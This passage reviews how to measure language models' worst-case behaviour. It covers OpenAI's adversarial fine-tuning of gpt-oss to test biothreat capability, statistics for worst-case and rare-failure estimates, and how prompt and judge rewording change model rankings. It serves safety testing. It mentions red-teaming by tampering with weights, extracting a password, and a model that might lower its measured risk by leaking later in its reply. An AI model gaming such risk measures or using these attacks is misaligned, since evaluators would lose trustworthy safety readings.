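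Fine-tuning had a large effect in biology. The released model scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the estimated level of human experts. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The training made little difference in cybersecurity, where no version of gpt-oss completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

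OpenAI compared these results with two standards. The first, an absolute one, was whether an attacker could bring the model to what the company calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned model did worse on nearly all of the company's own tests than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below that level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in either field.

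The second standard was whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what existing open models could already do in biology. On most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release.

The relative comparison was uneven because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals. In a ranking of models by worst case, this would be unfair to gpt-oss. For the release decision, it was a cautious error, since fine-tuned rivals would probably have scored higher and made gpt-oss's contribution look smaller. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in the relative standard itself. If every developer releases a model slightly more capable than the last, no single release adds much, but the releases together can pass the absolute threshold.

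The absolute standard depends on how good the search was. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the worst case, including small training sets, simple tools and no further pretraining on the biology documents they had filtered out. Outsiders can't tell how much room for error there was, because OpenAI has not published the thresholds. METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI only partly met METR's request for clear criteria for High capability. It told METR that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them.

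### How common such tests are

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of open models released in 2025, as of October. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tampering tests. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them, but buyers could not use these reports to compare the families' worst-case safety.

Some developers now endorse such tests. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. One of the two organisations behind the framework is Z.AI, whose GLM-4.5 was among the nine families with no reported tests. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines commits to safety testing and to staged releases that widen access step by step.

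When no defence works, a developer can still limit what an adversary can change by releasing the model in stages. People who use a model through a hosted service can reword their prompts, but they can't edit the weights unless the service offers fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way, giving access first to vetted security partners and then to a wider group. Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

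## Turning noisy test results into a worst-case score

Whether a tester changes prompts or weights, the result is a table of marks for each variant's answer to each question. To get one worst-case score per candidate, the tester averages over questions and takes the minimum over variants, and the order of these two steps matters. Chance errors can make the minimum too low, and it will be too high if nobody tested the worst variants.

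### The order of minimum and average

If a model answers one question on a two-question test correctly only under wording 1 and the other only under wording 2, its score under the worst wording is 50%, but the average of each question's worst result is 0%.

Let *s_i*(*c*, *p*) be the probability that candidate *c* answers question *i* correctly under perturbation *p*, and let *n* be the number of questions. The two scores are

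*W*(*c*) = min over *p* in *P* of (1/*n*) Σ_i *s_i*(*c*, *p*),

*W*_each(*c*) = (1/*n*) Σ_i min over *p* in *P* of *s_i*(*c*, *p*).

*W* applies to an adversary who makes one change for the whole test, as when a vendor replaces a prompt template or someone rounds a model's weights and uses only the rounded copy. *W*_each applies to an adversary who chooses a separate change for each question, such as an attacker who rephrases each harmful request until the model complies.

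*W*_each is never higher than *W*, and the two can rank models differently. Suppose one model fails the same 30% of questions under all five wordings on a list, so it scores 70% on both measures. Another model fails a different 20% under each wording, with no overlap, so its *W* is 80% and its *W*_each is zero. Wang and Scarlett's elimination method compares average scores, so on its own it finds the model with the best *W*.

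Random variation in a model's answers can make *W*_each look much worse than it is. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly under each of 20 wordings, the minimum probability is 90%. But if a tester records one answer per wording and counts any wrong answer as a failure on the whole question, the model will pass only 12% of the time. That figure is right for an attacker who can submit all 20 wordings and needs only one to work, but far too pessimistic for a user who sends a single request.

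### Why noise lowers the minimum

*Position* separates random error from the systematic shifts that wording, settings and context cause in a model's results. Repeating a test averages out the random error but not the shifts. A worst-case score should include the shifts and leave out the random error, but the lowest measured score includes both.

If 20 variants of one candidate each have a true accuracy of 80% and each is tested on 500 questions, each measured score has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 scores is expected to be about 3.3 points too low. The tester would then report a worst case of about 76.7%, even though no variant is worse than any other. With 100 variants, the expected error grows to 4.5 points. Hu and Tang found the opposite error, scores that are too high, in loops that keep the highest-scoring prompt.

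The bias is smaller when every variant answers the same questions. An unusually hard set of questions lowers all the scores together, and this shared error does not pull one variant below the rest. If the marks of every two variants have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For example, two variants that are both 80% accurate and whose marks differ on 8% of the questions have a correlation of 0.75. At that correlation, the bias halves to 1.7 points. The shared error remains and can make all the scores too high or too low by a point or two.

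Noise can also reverse a ranking, because it lowers the worst measured score more for consistent models than for fragile ones. Suppose one model scores 80% under all 20 wordings, while another scores 90% under 19 of them and 78% under the last. The first has the better worst case. But with 500 independent questions per wording, its lowest measured score is expected to be 76.7%, because any of the 20 scores could be low by chance. The fragile model's lowest measured score is expected to be about 78%, because its weakest wording is so far below the others that it almost always scores lowest.

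### Bad variants that the search misses

If 1% of possible rewordings are bad, a random sample of *m* rewordings misses all of them with probability 0.99^*m*. That probability is 37% for 100 rewordings and 5% for 300. If none of the *m* rewordings is bad, the tester can be 95% confident only that the share of bad rewordings is below about 3/*m*. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in a million are bad would take about three million random rewordings, none of them bad.

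With a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other. The next table divides 10,000 questions among different numbers of variants. The third column assumes independent errors.

| Variants | Questions per variant | Expected error in the minimum if every variant scores 80% | Chance of missing every bad variant if 1% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 3.3 points too low | 82% |
| 50 | 200 | 6.4 points too low | 61% |
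| 100 | 100 | 10 points too low | 37% |

The two errors don't reliably cancel. The noise error depends on how many variants have similar scores, and the search error depends on how many bad variants exist and how bad they are, which the tester doesn't know.

A search that builds each rewording on earlier results may find a rare bad one much sooner than random sampling would. But if the search finds none, there is no bound like 3/*m* on the share of rewordings that are bad. A tester can use both methods and report the lowest score from the search along with the bound from the random sample.

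### Searching and re-scoring on separate data

Using different questions to find the worst variant and to measure it removes the noise error. For *W*, the tester can proceed as follows.

1. Set the same limits for every candidate: the allowed changes, the number of variants, the questions per variant and the number of search attempts.
2. Divide the questions at random into a search part and a confirmation part.
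3. Score each candidate's variants on the search part, and pick the variant with the lowest score.
4. Re-score that variant on the confirmation part, and report this result with its confidence bounds.
5. Report how many variants the search covered and how it produced them.

For the 20 equally good variants, the re-scored result is expected to be 80%, the true value. With 500 confirmation questions, its 95% confidence interval is about ±3.5 points. The tester must not resume the search after a disappointing confirmation result, because choosing among several confirmation results would bring the bias back.

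Re-scoring can err slightly in the other direction because the search may pick the wrong variant. Model B from the running example has true scores of 85, 84, 82 and 80 under its four wordings. With 500 search questions per wording and independent errors, the search picks wording 3 instead of wording 4 about a fifth of the time. The lowest search score then averages about 79.6 and the re-scored result about 80.6, while the true minimum is 80. In general, the lowest search score averages no more than the true minimum of the tested variants, and the re-scored result averages no less, so a large gap between them is a sign that the search part was too small.

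An upper bound on any one variant's score is also an upper bound on the candidate's worst-case score, but a lower bound on the worst case has to hold for every variant at once. With 20 variants and 500 confirmation questions each, one-sided Hoeffding lower bounds are 7.7 points below the measured scores, compared with 5.5 points for a single variant chosen beforehand.

For *W*_each, the tester has to split repeated answers rather than questions, because each question has its own worst wording. The tester uses some answers to find that wording and new ones to score it. If the model answers the same way every time, no split is needed, and the lowest score among the tested wordings is exact for each question.

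Searching equally hard for each candidate's worst case means running the same general attacks on every candidate and giving each an equal budget for attacks designed against it. If all the candidates fail, as the tampered models in TamperBench did, more careful scoring still won't separate them.

### Ignoring the rarest changes

The minimum treats a wording that one user in a million would choose the same way as one that half of them choose. A deployer who knows how often each wording occurs can use value at risk instead. Nguyen, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Value-at-Risk Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, study this goal for functions with a random input. Let *Z* be a perturbation drawn at random and α a small probability. The value at risk is

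*V*_α(*c*) = the lowest score ω for which P(*S*(*c*, *Z*) ≤ ω) ≥ α.

The probability that the candidate scores below *V*_α is at most α. The table applies this to the running example, with all four wordings equally likely. The last row uses a related measure, conditional value at risk, which is the average score in the worst fraction α of cases.

| Measure | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
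| Value at risk, α = 10% | 61 | 80 | 74 | B |
| Value at risk, α = 30% | 88 | 82 | 75 | A |
| Average of the worst 30% | 65.5 | 80.3 | 74.2 | B |

Wording 4 occurs 25% of the time, so value at risk ignores it once α is above 25%. If wording 4 made up only 5% of requests, A would already be the best choice at α = 10%. Value at risk also doesn't reflect how bad the ignored cases are, so A's figure in the second row would still be 88 if A scored zero under wording 4.

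Sampling can give a cautious estimate of value at risk without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. The lowest score among 59 random wordings is at or below the 5% value at risk with 95% probability, provided the measured scores are accurate. Value at risk suits a deployer who has records of real requests and can accept poor results in a stated share of cases, but not one facing an attacker, who will look for the wordings it leaves out.

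Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm, V-UCB, uses the same confidence bounds as StableOpt. In each round, it replaces every score with its upper bound and picks the candidate with the highest value at risk. It must then choose a perturbation to test, and testing one whose score sets a limit on the value at risk may reveal nothing new. Suppose three wordings are equally likely and α is 40%, so the value at risk is the second-lowest score. One wording is known to score exactly 0.6, another exactly 0.8, and the third somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9. The value at risk must lie between 0.6 and 0.8. Only testing the third wording can narrow this range, because the two scores that set its limits are already known exactly.

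V-UCB therefore tests a perturbation whose confidence interval contains the whole interval for the value at risk. Nguyen and colleagues call this a lacing value and prove that one always exists. The regret in each round is at most the width of the confidence interval at the tested perturbation, so the rest of StableOpt's proof still applies. After *T* tests, the recommended candidate's value at risk is within √(*C*₁β_Tγ_T/*T*) of the best, with high probability.

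V-UCB's rule becomes StableOpt's as α approaches zero. The proof first shows that the value at risk approaches the minimum. The value at risk never rises as α shrinks, so it approaches some limit. That limit can't be below the minimum, because no perturbation scores lower than that. If the limit were above the score of some perturbation *z*, then, because the function is continuous, scores would be below the limit throughout a small region around *z*. That region has some positive probability α₀, so the value at risk at α₀ would also be below the limit. This is impossible, because the value at risk would then have to rise to reach the limit as α shrinks further.

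The same argument applies to the confidence bounds. V-UCB then chooses the candidate whose lowest upper bound is highest, which is step 1 of StableOpt. The only lacing values left are the perturbations with the lowest lower bound, which is where StableOpt tests. For a finite list, the two rules already coincide when α is no larger than the smallest probability on the list. This result requires every relevant perturbation to have some chance of occurring. If a deployer's records don't include an attacker's wording, no choice of α will add it.

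### Forecasting failures too rare to test

Some failures matter even at rates far below 1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying a measured failure rate by the number of requests, assuming requests are independent. If one model fails once in 10,000 requests and another once in a million, both will probably complete a test of 1,000 prompts without failing. Over ten million requests, the first would fail 1,000 times on average and the second 10 times.

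In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from tests in which none occurs. They estimate the probability *p* that each prompt would cause a failure, rather than recording only whether it did. They then convert *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed each one. They extend the line to forecast the failure probability that one prompt in *n* will exceed, where *n* is much larger than the number of prompts tested. This extrapolates the value at risk to values of α that the sample is too small to reach.

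Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above *p* = 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above *p* = 0.01. Using ten times as many prompts halves −ln *p*, which is the same as taking the square root of *p*. If this pattern continues, *p* will be 0.1 for one prompt in 10,000 and 0.32 for one in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a particular harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. They did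 not test how accurate the forecasts are when deployment prompts differ in kind from the test prompts.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses three sources of error in these forecasts. First, by chance, the highest score in a small test is on average rarer than its place on the line implies, which tends to make the line too steep and the forecast too high. Second, the true relationship may be curved. Third, deployment may contain a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. The line then describes only the common kinds, and the forecast can be much too low.

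Forecasts were also too low on real chat prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights, they underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The error depends on each model's pattern of failures, so it can affect rankings. If a model's results on common prompts are little help in predicting its results on rare ones, as with A's collapse under wording 4, no forecasting method can make up for the missing information.

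Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. The models had at most 8 billion weights, and training needed many prompts of the kinds the model would later face. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model trained this way might lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked for this in one version of the game and found no leaks.

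*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) reaches rare failures in steps instead of extrapolating. Its method, RareTrap, starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the most severe responses. It varies these to build a new set of 1,000 prompts whose responses are all at least that severe, then repeats the process. Each step reaches a region with about a tenth of the previous region's probability. For severe repetition in Qwen3-14B, 41% of the prompts crossed the threshold after three steps, so the estimated probability was 0.1³ × 0.41, or about 1 in 2,400. This took 3,700 tests. That many random prompts would have produced one or two failures on average, too few for a reliable estimate.

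The estimate depends heavily on which random prompts RareTrap starts from. RareTrap uses a second model's embeddings to turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, and changing the second model changed some results by up to a hundredfold. Under one set of prompts, the rate of severe repetition was 5.7% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and 5.0% for Qwen3.8-27B. Under another, Nemotron's rate was seven times Qwen's. A fair comparison therefore needs the same prompt distribution for every candidate, and even then the size of the gap may not carry over to other prompts. Eshra and colleagues present their results as controlled comparisons, not as estimates of how often users will see these failures. They checked RareTrap against direct sampling in four cases and make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer failures.

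A rare failure can come from a rare prompt or from an unlikely harmful answer to an ordinary one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) studies the second kind of failure and finds that in many cases a model that appears safe would still produce harmful outputs at the scale of a real deployment. The method uses a deliberately unsafe version of the model to estimate the probability of such outputs, so the tester needs access to the weights. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, a risk that a search for the single worst prompt would miss.

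### Keeping above a threshold when the size of the change is unknown

Some deployers know what score they need but not how much others will change the candidate. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* replaces StableOpt's known limit ε with a required score τ, and offers two ways to choose a point. One minimises fragility, the largest shortfall below τ per unit of change:

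κ_τ(*x*) = max over δ ≠ 0 of (τ − *f*(*x* + δ))/dist(*x*, *x* + δ).

Fragility is zero if the score never drops below τ and infinite if *f*(*x*) is below τ before any change. The other maximises the critical radius ε_τ(*x*), the largest distance within which every change keeps the score at or above τ.

To apply these to the running example, suppose wordings 2, 3 and 4 are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the original. The critical radius below is the distance from the original to the furthest wording the candidate tolerates.

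| Measure | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragility, τ = 75 | 4.7 | 0 | 0.3 | B |
| Critical radius, τ = 75 | 2 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Fragility, τ = 85 | 8.0 | 1.7 | Infinite | B |
| Critical radius, τ = 85 | 2 | 0 | None | A |

With a threshold of 85, the two measures rank A and B differently. B drops below 85 at the slightest rewording, but never by more than 5 points. A stays above 85 for wordings 2 and 3, then falls to 61. B is better for a deployer who can accept a small shortfall, while A is better if any result below 85 is useless and severe rewordings are unlikely. The paper also defines a family of measures between these two, with a parameter that sets how much small changes count relative to large ones.

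Fragility is of limited use for prompts because there is no reliable way to measure the distance between two pieces of text. Critical radius requires less information. If every candidate faces the same list of changes, the ranking depends only on their order from mild to severe, so the tester doesn't need to assign them numbers. For weight changes, the distance could be the number of steps an attacker trains the model. A developer who reports that a defence withstands 1,000 steps is reporting a critical radius. A weak search will overestimate this radius, just as it overestimates a worst-case score.

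The paper's two algorithms replace the unknown function with its upper confidence bound. AdveRS-1 picks the point with the lowest fragility under that bound, and AdveRS-2 picks the one with the largest critical radius. The adversary then moves the point, and the algorithm observes a noisy result at the new position. Lenient regret adds up the shortfalls below τ, counting nothing when the score is high enough:

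*R_T* = Σ_t max(0, τ − *f*(*x_t*)),

where *x_t* is the position after the adversary's move in round *t*.

For AdveRS-2, this total is at most 4β_T√(*T*γ_T) with high probability, where β_T corresponds to √β_T in StableOpt's bounds. The proof assumes that the adversary's limit never exceeds the best critical radius. Under this assumption, AdveRS-2 always picks a point whose upper bound stays at or above τ wherever the adversary can move it, so any shortfall is no larger than the uncertainty at the tested position. Each test reduces that uncertainty. When the bound grows more slowly than *T*, the average shortfall goes to zero.

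AdveRS-1 doesn't need this condition, but its bound has an extra term, *B* Σ_t ε_t, where ε_t is the adversary's limit in round *t*. No algorithm can avoid such a term in general. For example, if *f*(*x*) = *x* on the interval from 0 to 1 and τ is 1, an adversary who can move any point down by 0.1 causes a shortfall of at least 0.1 in every round. A second kind of regret accounts for this shortfall by comparing the result with τ − κ_τε_t, the score that the least fragile point can guarantee. Under this second measure, AdveRS-1's bound loses the extra term and matches AdveRS-2's. The proofs for AdveRS-1 measure distance with the kernel, but the experiments use ordinary distance.

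In an experiment on a modified version of the polynomial used to test StableOpt, the adversary could move the point by up to 0.5. StableOpt did poorly when it assumed a limit four times or half the true one, while AdveRS-2 kept reaching the threshold. With a true limit of 1.5, no point could guarantee the threshold and every method fell short. In another experiment, the algorithms chose insulin doses for simulated patients whose carbohydrate intake differed from what they had announced. StableOpt did best when it had the right limit, but both AdveRS algorithms beat it when the limit was wrong. These comparisons use lenient regret, which favours methods designed to reach a threshold over StableOpt, which is designed to raise the minimum as far as possible.

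Robust satisficing suits a deployer who has a firm requirement, such as a contract that specifies 75% accuracy, but little idea how heavily users will edit the prompt. It is little help in choosing the required score τ. If τ is above every candidate's nominal score, no candidate qualifies, and if τ is very low, all of them may qualify.

### When to use an average

Estimating an average over wordings takes much less testing than estimating a minimum. For an average, the tester can give each question one randomly chosen wording, so 500 questions per candidate are enough for a standard error of about 1.7 points, however many wordings there are. For a minimum, the tester must estimate the score for every wording separately, which takes 500 questions per wording for the same precision.

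An average is also less sensitive than a minimum to a faulty paraphrase, which changes the average only slightly. But *Position* points out that treating an average as a measure of ability assumes that the effects of wording cancel out across natural phrasings. Most benchmarks supply only one phrasing per question, so adding more questions doesn't test this assumption.

In the running example, if wording 4 makes up 5% of requests and the others share the rest equally, A averages 88.6 and B averages 83.5. A firm that sorts many documents and can correct mistakes cheaply should then choose A.

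The choice is harder if one group of users normally writes in the style of wording 4, perhaps because they are using a second language. Those users would get a score of 61 every time, however high the scores were for other users. The deployer can then average over wordings within each group and choose the candidate whose lowest group average is highest.

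## Whether model rankings change when prompts are altered

Altering prompts often reorders models with similar scores but less often displaces a clear leader. Researchers disagree about how much of the reordering comes from the models and how much from the software or judge models that grade their answers. Most studies compare the order of models before and after one change to the prompt, which doesn't rank them by worst case because each model's lowest score may come from a different change.

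### An early worst-case ranking

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) ranks seven models on RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark of requests like those people send to chatbots. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and corrected them. GPT-4 Turbo then estimated the probability that each model's answer was better than GPT-4 Turbo's own. The worst-case score for a request is the lowest of these probabilities across the original wording and its ten paraphrases, so the wording that determines the score can differ between requests.

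| Model | Original wording | Worst wording | Change in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 32.2 | 9.4 | 1 → 1 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6 | 8.7 | 2 → 2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 27.5 | 4.8 | 3 → 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 25.6 | 5.4 | 4 → 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6 | 4.2 | 5 → 7 |
| ChatGPT | 17.5 | 5.4 | 6 → 3 |
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 16.3 | 4.4 | 7 → 6 |

The top two models kept their places, so a buyer who chose the top model on the original wording would also have picked the one with the best worst-case score. Further down, ChatGPT rose from sixth to third and Mistral-7B fell from fifth to last. These lower places mean little, because the last five worst-case scores lie within 1.2 points of each other, and ChatGPT beat Llama-2-7B by only 0.02. Averaging over all eleven wordings gives another order, with Gemma-1.1-7B first at 31.0 and Llama-2-70B second at 29.2.

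The models mostly did worst on different wordings. Cao and colleagues ranked the eleven wordings of each request by how well each model did on them, then measured the models' agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W averaged 0.238 over the seven models, close to the average of 1/7, or 0.14, for seven unrelated rankings. This corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.11 between any two models.

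Cao and colleagues report more agreement within model families, with a W of 0.443 for the three Llama models and 0.548 for the two Gemma models. But W is higher by chance when there are fewer rankings. Those values correspond to average correlations of 0.16 and 0.10, so models within a family agree hardly more than the whole group does. The two Gemma models shared the same worst wording on 13% of requests, compared with about 9% expected by chance. A tester therefore can't use the same harmful wording on every candidate.

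### What Brittlebench changes and measures

Romanou and colleagues tested eight newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using 15 perturbations. Six of these damage words or spacing, for example by adding typing errors or splitting words. Three pad the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines. Three add material, such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and three paraphrase the question. Some changes are severe. At the standard setting for typing errors, each word has a 50% chance of containing one.

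They count a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions altered in the four riskiest ways (typing errors, and removing, merging or splitting words) and rejected five (0.2%). The changes in those five damaged important words or symbols, such as by splitting "greater than".

Three people also labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases. Since GPT-5 passed nearly everything, most of the disagreements were probably over questions that the people thought the change had damaged. The true share of damaged questions could therefore be several percent, enough to explain part of the fall in accuracy under these four changes.

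Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's marks comes from the prompt. Let *q_i* be the share of perturbations under which the model answers question *i* correctly. The variance of all its marks is then

(variance of *q_i* over questions) + (average of *q_i*(1 − *q_i*)).

The variance of *q_i* is large when the model consistently answers some questions correctly and others incorrectly. The average of *q_i*(1 − *q_i*) is large when the model often answers the same question correctly under one perturbation and incorrectly under another. The model's brittleness is this average as a share of the sum of these two quantities. Brittleness is zero for a model that always answers the same 70% of questions correctly and the rest incorrectly, and 100% for a model that answers every question correctly under 70% of perturbations.

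Brittleness was about half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Each test ran only once, so the figures include any randomness in a model's answers, and Romanou and colleagues treat them as upper bounds. A ranking can be stable even when brittleness is high. Both models in the example could score exactly 70% under every perturbation if the second model's errors are evenly spread.

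### The order after one change and the order by worst case

The 63% rate of ranking changes among the six open-weight models comes from comparing them on each benchmark separately. How much the ranking changed depended heavily on how the prompt was altered. With no worked examples in the prompt, padding with blank lines gave an average Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the original ranking, while adding spaces around punctuation gave 0.91. Among six models, the correlation is 0.94 if two neighbours swap places and 0.66 if one model falls three places.

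Averaging each model's accuracy over the six benchmarks makes their ranking more stable. Only six of the 15 perturbations then change the order of the open-weight models, and only padding with spaces changes which of them ranks first.

The same averages give a worst-case ranking of all eight models, where the adversary applies one perturbation to the whole test.

| Model | Nominal score | Worst-case score | Most harmful perturbation | Change in place |
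|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | Typing errors | 1 → 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 72.2 | Runs of extra spaces | 2 → 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 62.0 | Quotation marks | 3 → 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 66.4 | Typing errors | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 64.7 | Typing errors | 5 → 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | Typing errors | 6 → 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 54.2 | Quotation marks | 7 → 7 |
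| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 21.9 | Quotation marks | 8 → 8 |

The worst-case ranking differs from the nominal one only because Qwen3-8B falls from third to fifth. Qwen3-32B ranks first in both. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 comes first under three of the 15 individual perturbations, in two of them by less than half a point. A buyer who looked at only one altered prompt could therefore have chosen Claude over Qwen3-32B, which has the better worst case.

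This ranking is limited evidence about current models. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its place is poor evidence of how it performs at normal settings, and newer models have since appeared, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. More reasoning may not remove the sensitivity to prompt changes, though. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy, but three of the most harmful word-level changes still lowered it by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without the reasoning.

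The adversary could also combine changes. Pairs of perturbations lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, far more than single perturbations did. Adding such pairs to the list of perturbations would lower worst-case scores and might change the models' ranking.

### Correct answers that the marking misses

Some of Brittlebench's results suggest that its marking software, which looks for a letter inside a specified tag, failed to read the answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% when the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, well below the 20–25% expected from guessing on questions with four or five options. Qwen3-32B scored only 65% on GSM8K with unaltered prompts, although Dufour and colleagues recorded 87.5% for a much smaller model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

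Rankings can depend on such failures. On GSM8K with unaltered prompts, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54% and Qwen3-32B scored 65%. Padding the prompts reversed their order, with Qwen's average falling to 20% and Llama's only to 49%. Romanou and colleagues interpret Qwen's fall as unstable reasoning, because they saw no obvious damage to the structure of its answers. A marking problem is also plausible, because Qwen's score was already low with unaltered prompts.

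Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that marking methods cause much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, conventional marking took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. They compared this with marking by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether the model's written answer matched the correct one.

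The next table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings of the same four open models under different templates.

| Benchmark | Conventional marking | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of four gives a correlation of 0.80 with the original order. The order on ARC-Challenge therefore rarely changed by more than one swap when a model judged the answers, but the order on GPQA Diamond still changed considerably. GPQA Diamond is a short test, so small differences between models could easily reverse. On MATH, a set of competition problems, even conventional marking gave a correlation of 0.96, because the software could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions.

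Accuracy also varied less under the judge. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The four open models had standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.1 points under the judge, while their average scores ranged from 82.6% to 90.3%. Most differences between the models were therefore larger than the effect of the template, except the one between Llama-3.1 and Ministral, whose averages are 0.9 points apart.

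To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the mark was the same under every template. But the mark changed at least once for 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions, so an adversary who chooses the template separately for each question would still find many to exploit.

Hua and colleagues varied instructions and answer formats but did not add typing errors or padding, so these results don't refute all of *Brittlebench*. The two studies broadly agree about paraphrases. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrases lowered average accuracy by less than 1.2 points for every model except GPT-5, which lost up to 5.7 points.

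Whether a badly formatted answer should count as a failure depends on the application. Someone reading a chatbot's reply can find the right answer without its tag, but a program that uses the tag to extract the answer can't. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level changes to the prompts cut the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 37% to below 1%. The model had copied the broken spelling into its code, so the programs no longer ran, which is a real failure for a user who needs working code.

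### Judges that change their verdicts

A judge's own prompt can also affect the results. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) responds directly to Hua and colleagues by measuring how much rewording a judge's instructions changes its verdicts. In one pair of prompts, the same statement appears with "Is this statement factually correct?" and with "Is the following statement accurate?"

Judges sometimes give different verdicts when the same instruction is repeated. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore repeated each instruction and subtracted the judge's agreement across repeats from its agreement across rewordings. A judge that gives the same verdict on 99% of repeats and 93% of rewordings has lost 6 points of agreement. They tested 25 judges on 880 items and left out results where a judge's agreement across repeats was below 90%.

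| Judge's task | Average loss of agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

Seven of the judges come from one developer and may share weaknesses. When Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for this, only the losses for coherence and truth clearly exceeded their 2-point threshold. They also did not get independent confirmation that the paired instructions call for the same judgement.

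This evidence shows that judges need testing, but it only partly rebuts Hua and colleagues' findings. Their judge compared each answer with a known correct one, which is usually easier than rating coherence or checking a fact unaided. They also repeated the ARC-Challenge test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and got nearly the same rank correlation, 0.96 instead of 0.95. However, they did not test how rewording the judge's instructions affects the ranking.

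*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested whether rewording a judge's instructions changes how it ranks models, using four models' answers to SQuAD v2, a reading test with known answers. Across five wordings, the average Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.18, so two rankings disagreed, on average, about the order of between two and three of the six pairs of models. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth.

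By contrast, the model ranking never changed on one set of everyday dialogues. The SQuAD judge rated correctness from 1 to 5, while Hua and colleagues' judge only checked whether answers matched. That may explain some of the difference in results, since Bellibatlu and colleagues also found that ratings were the least stable kind of verdict.

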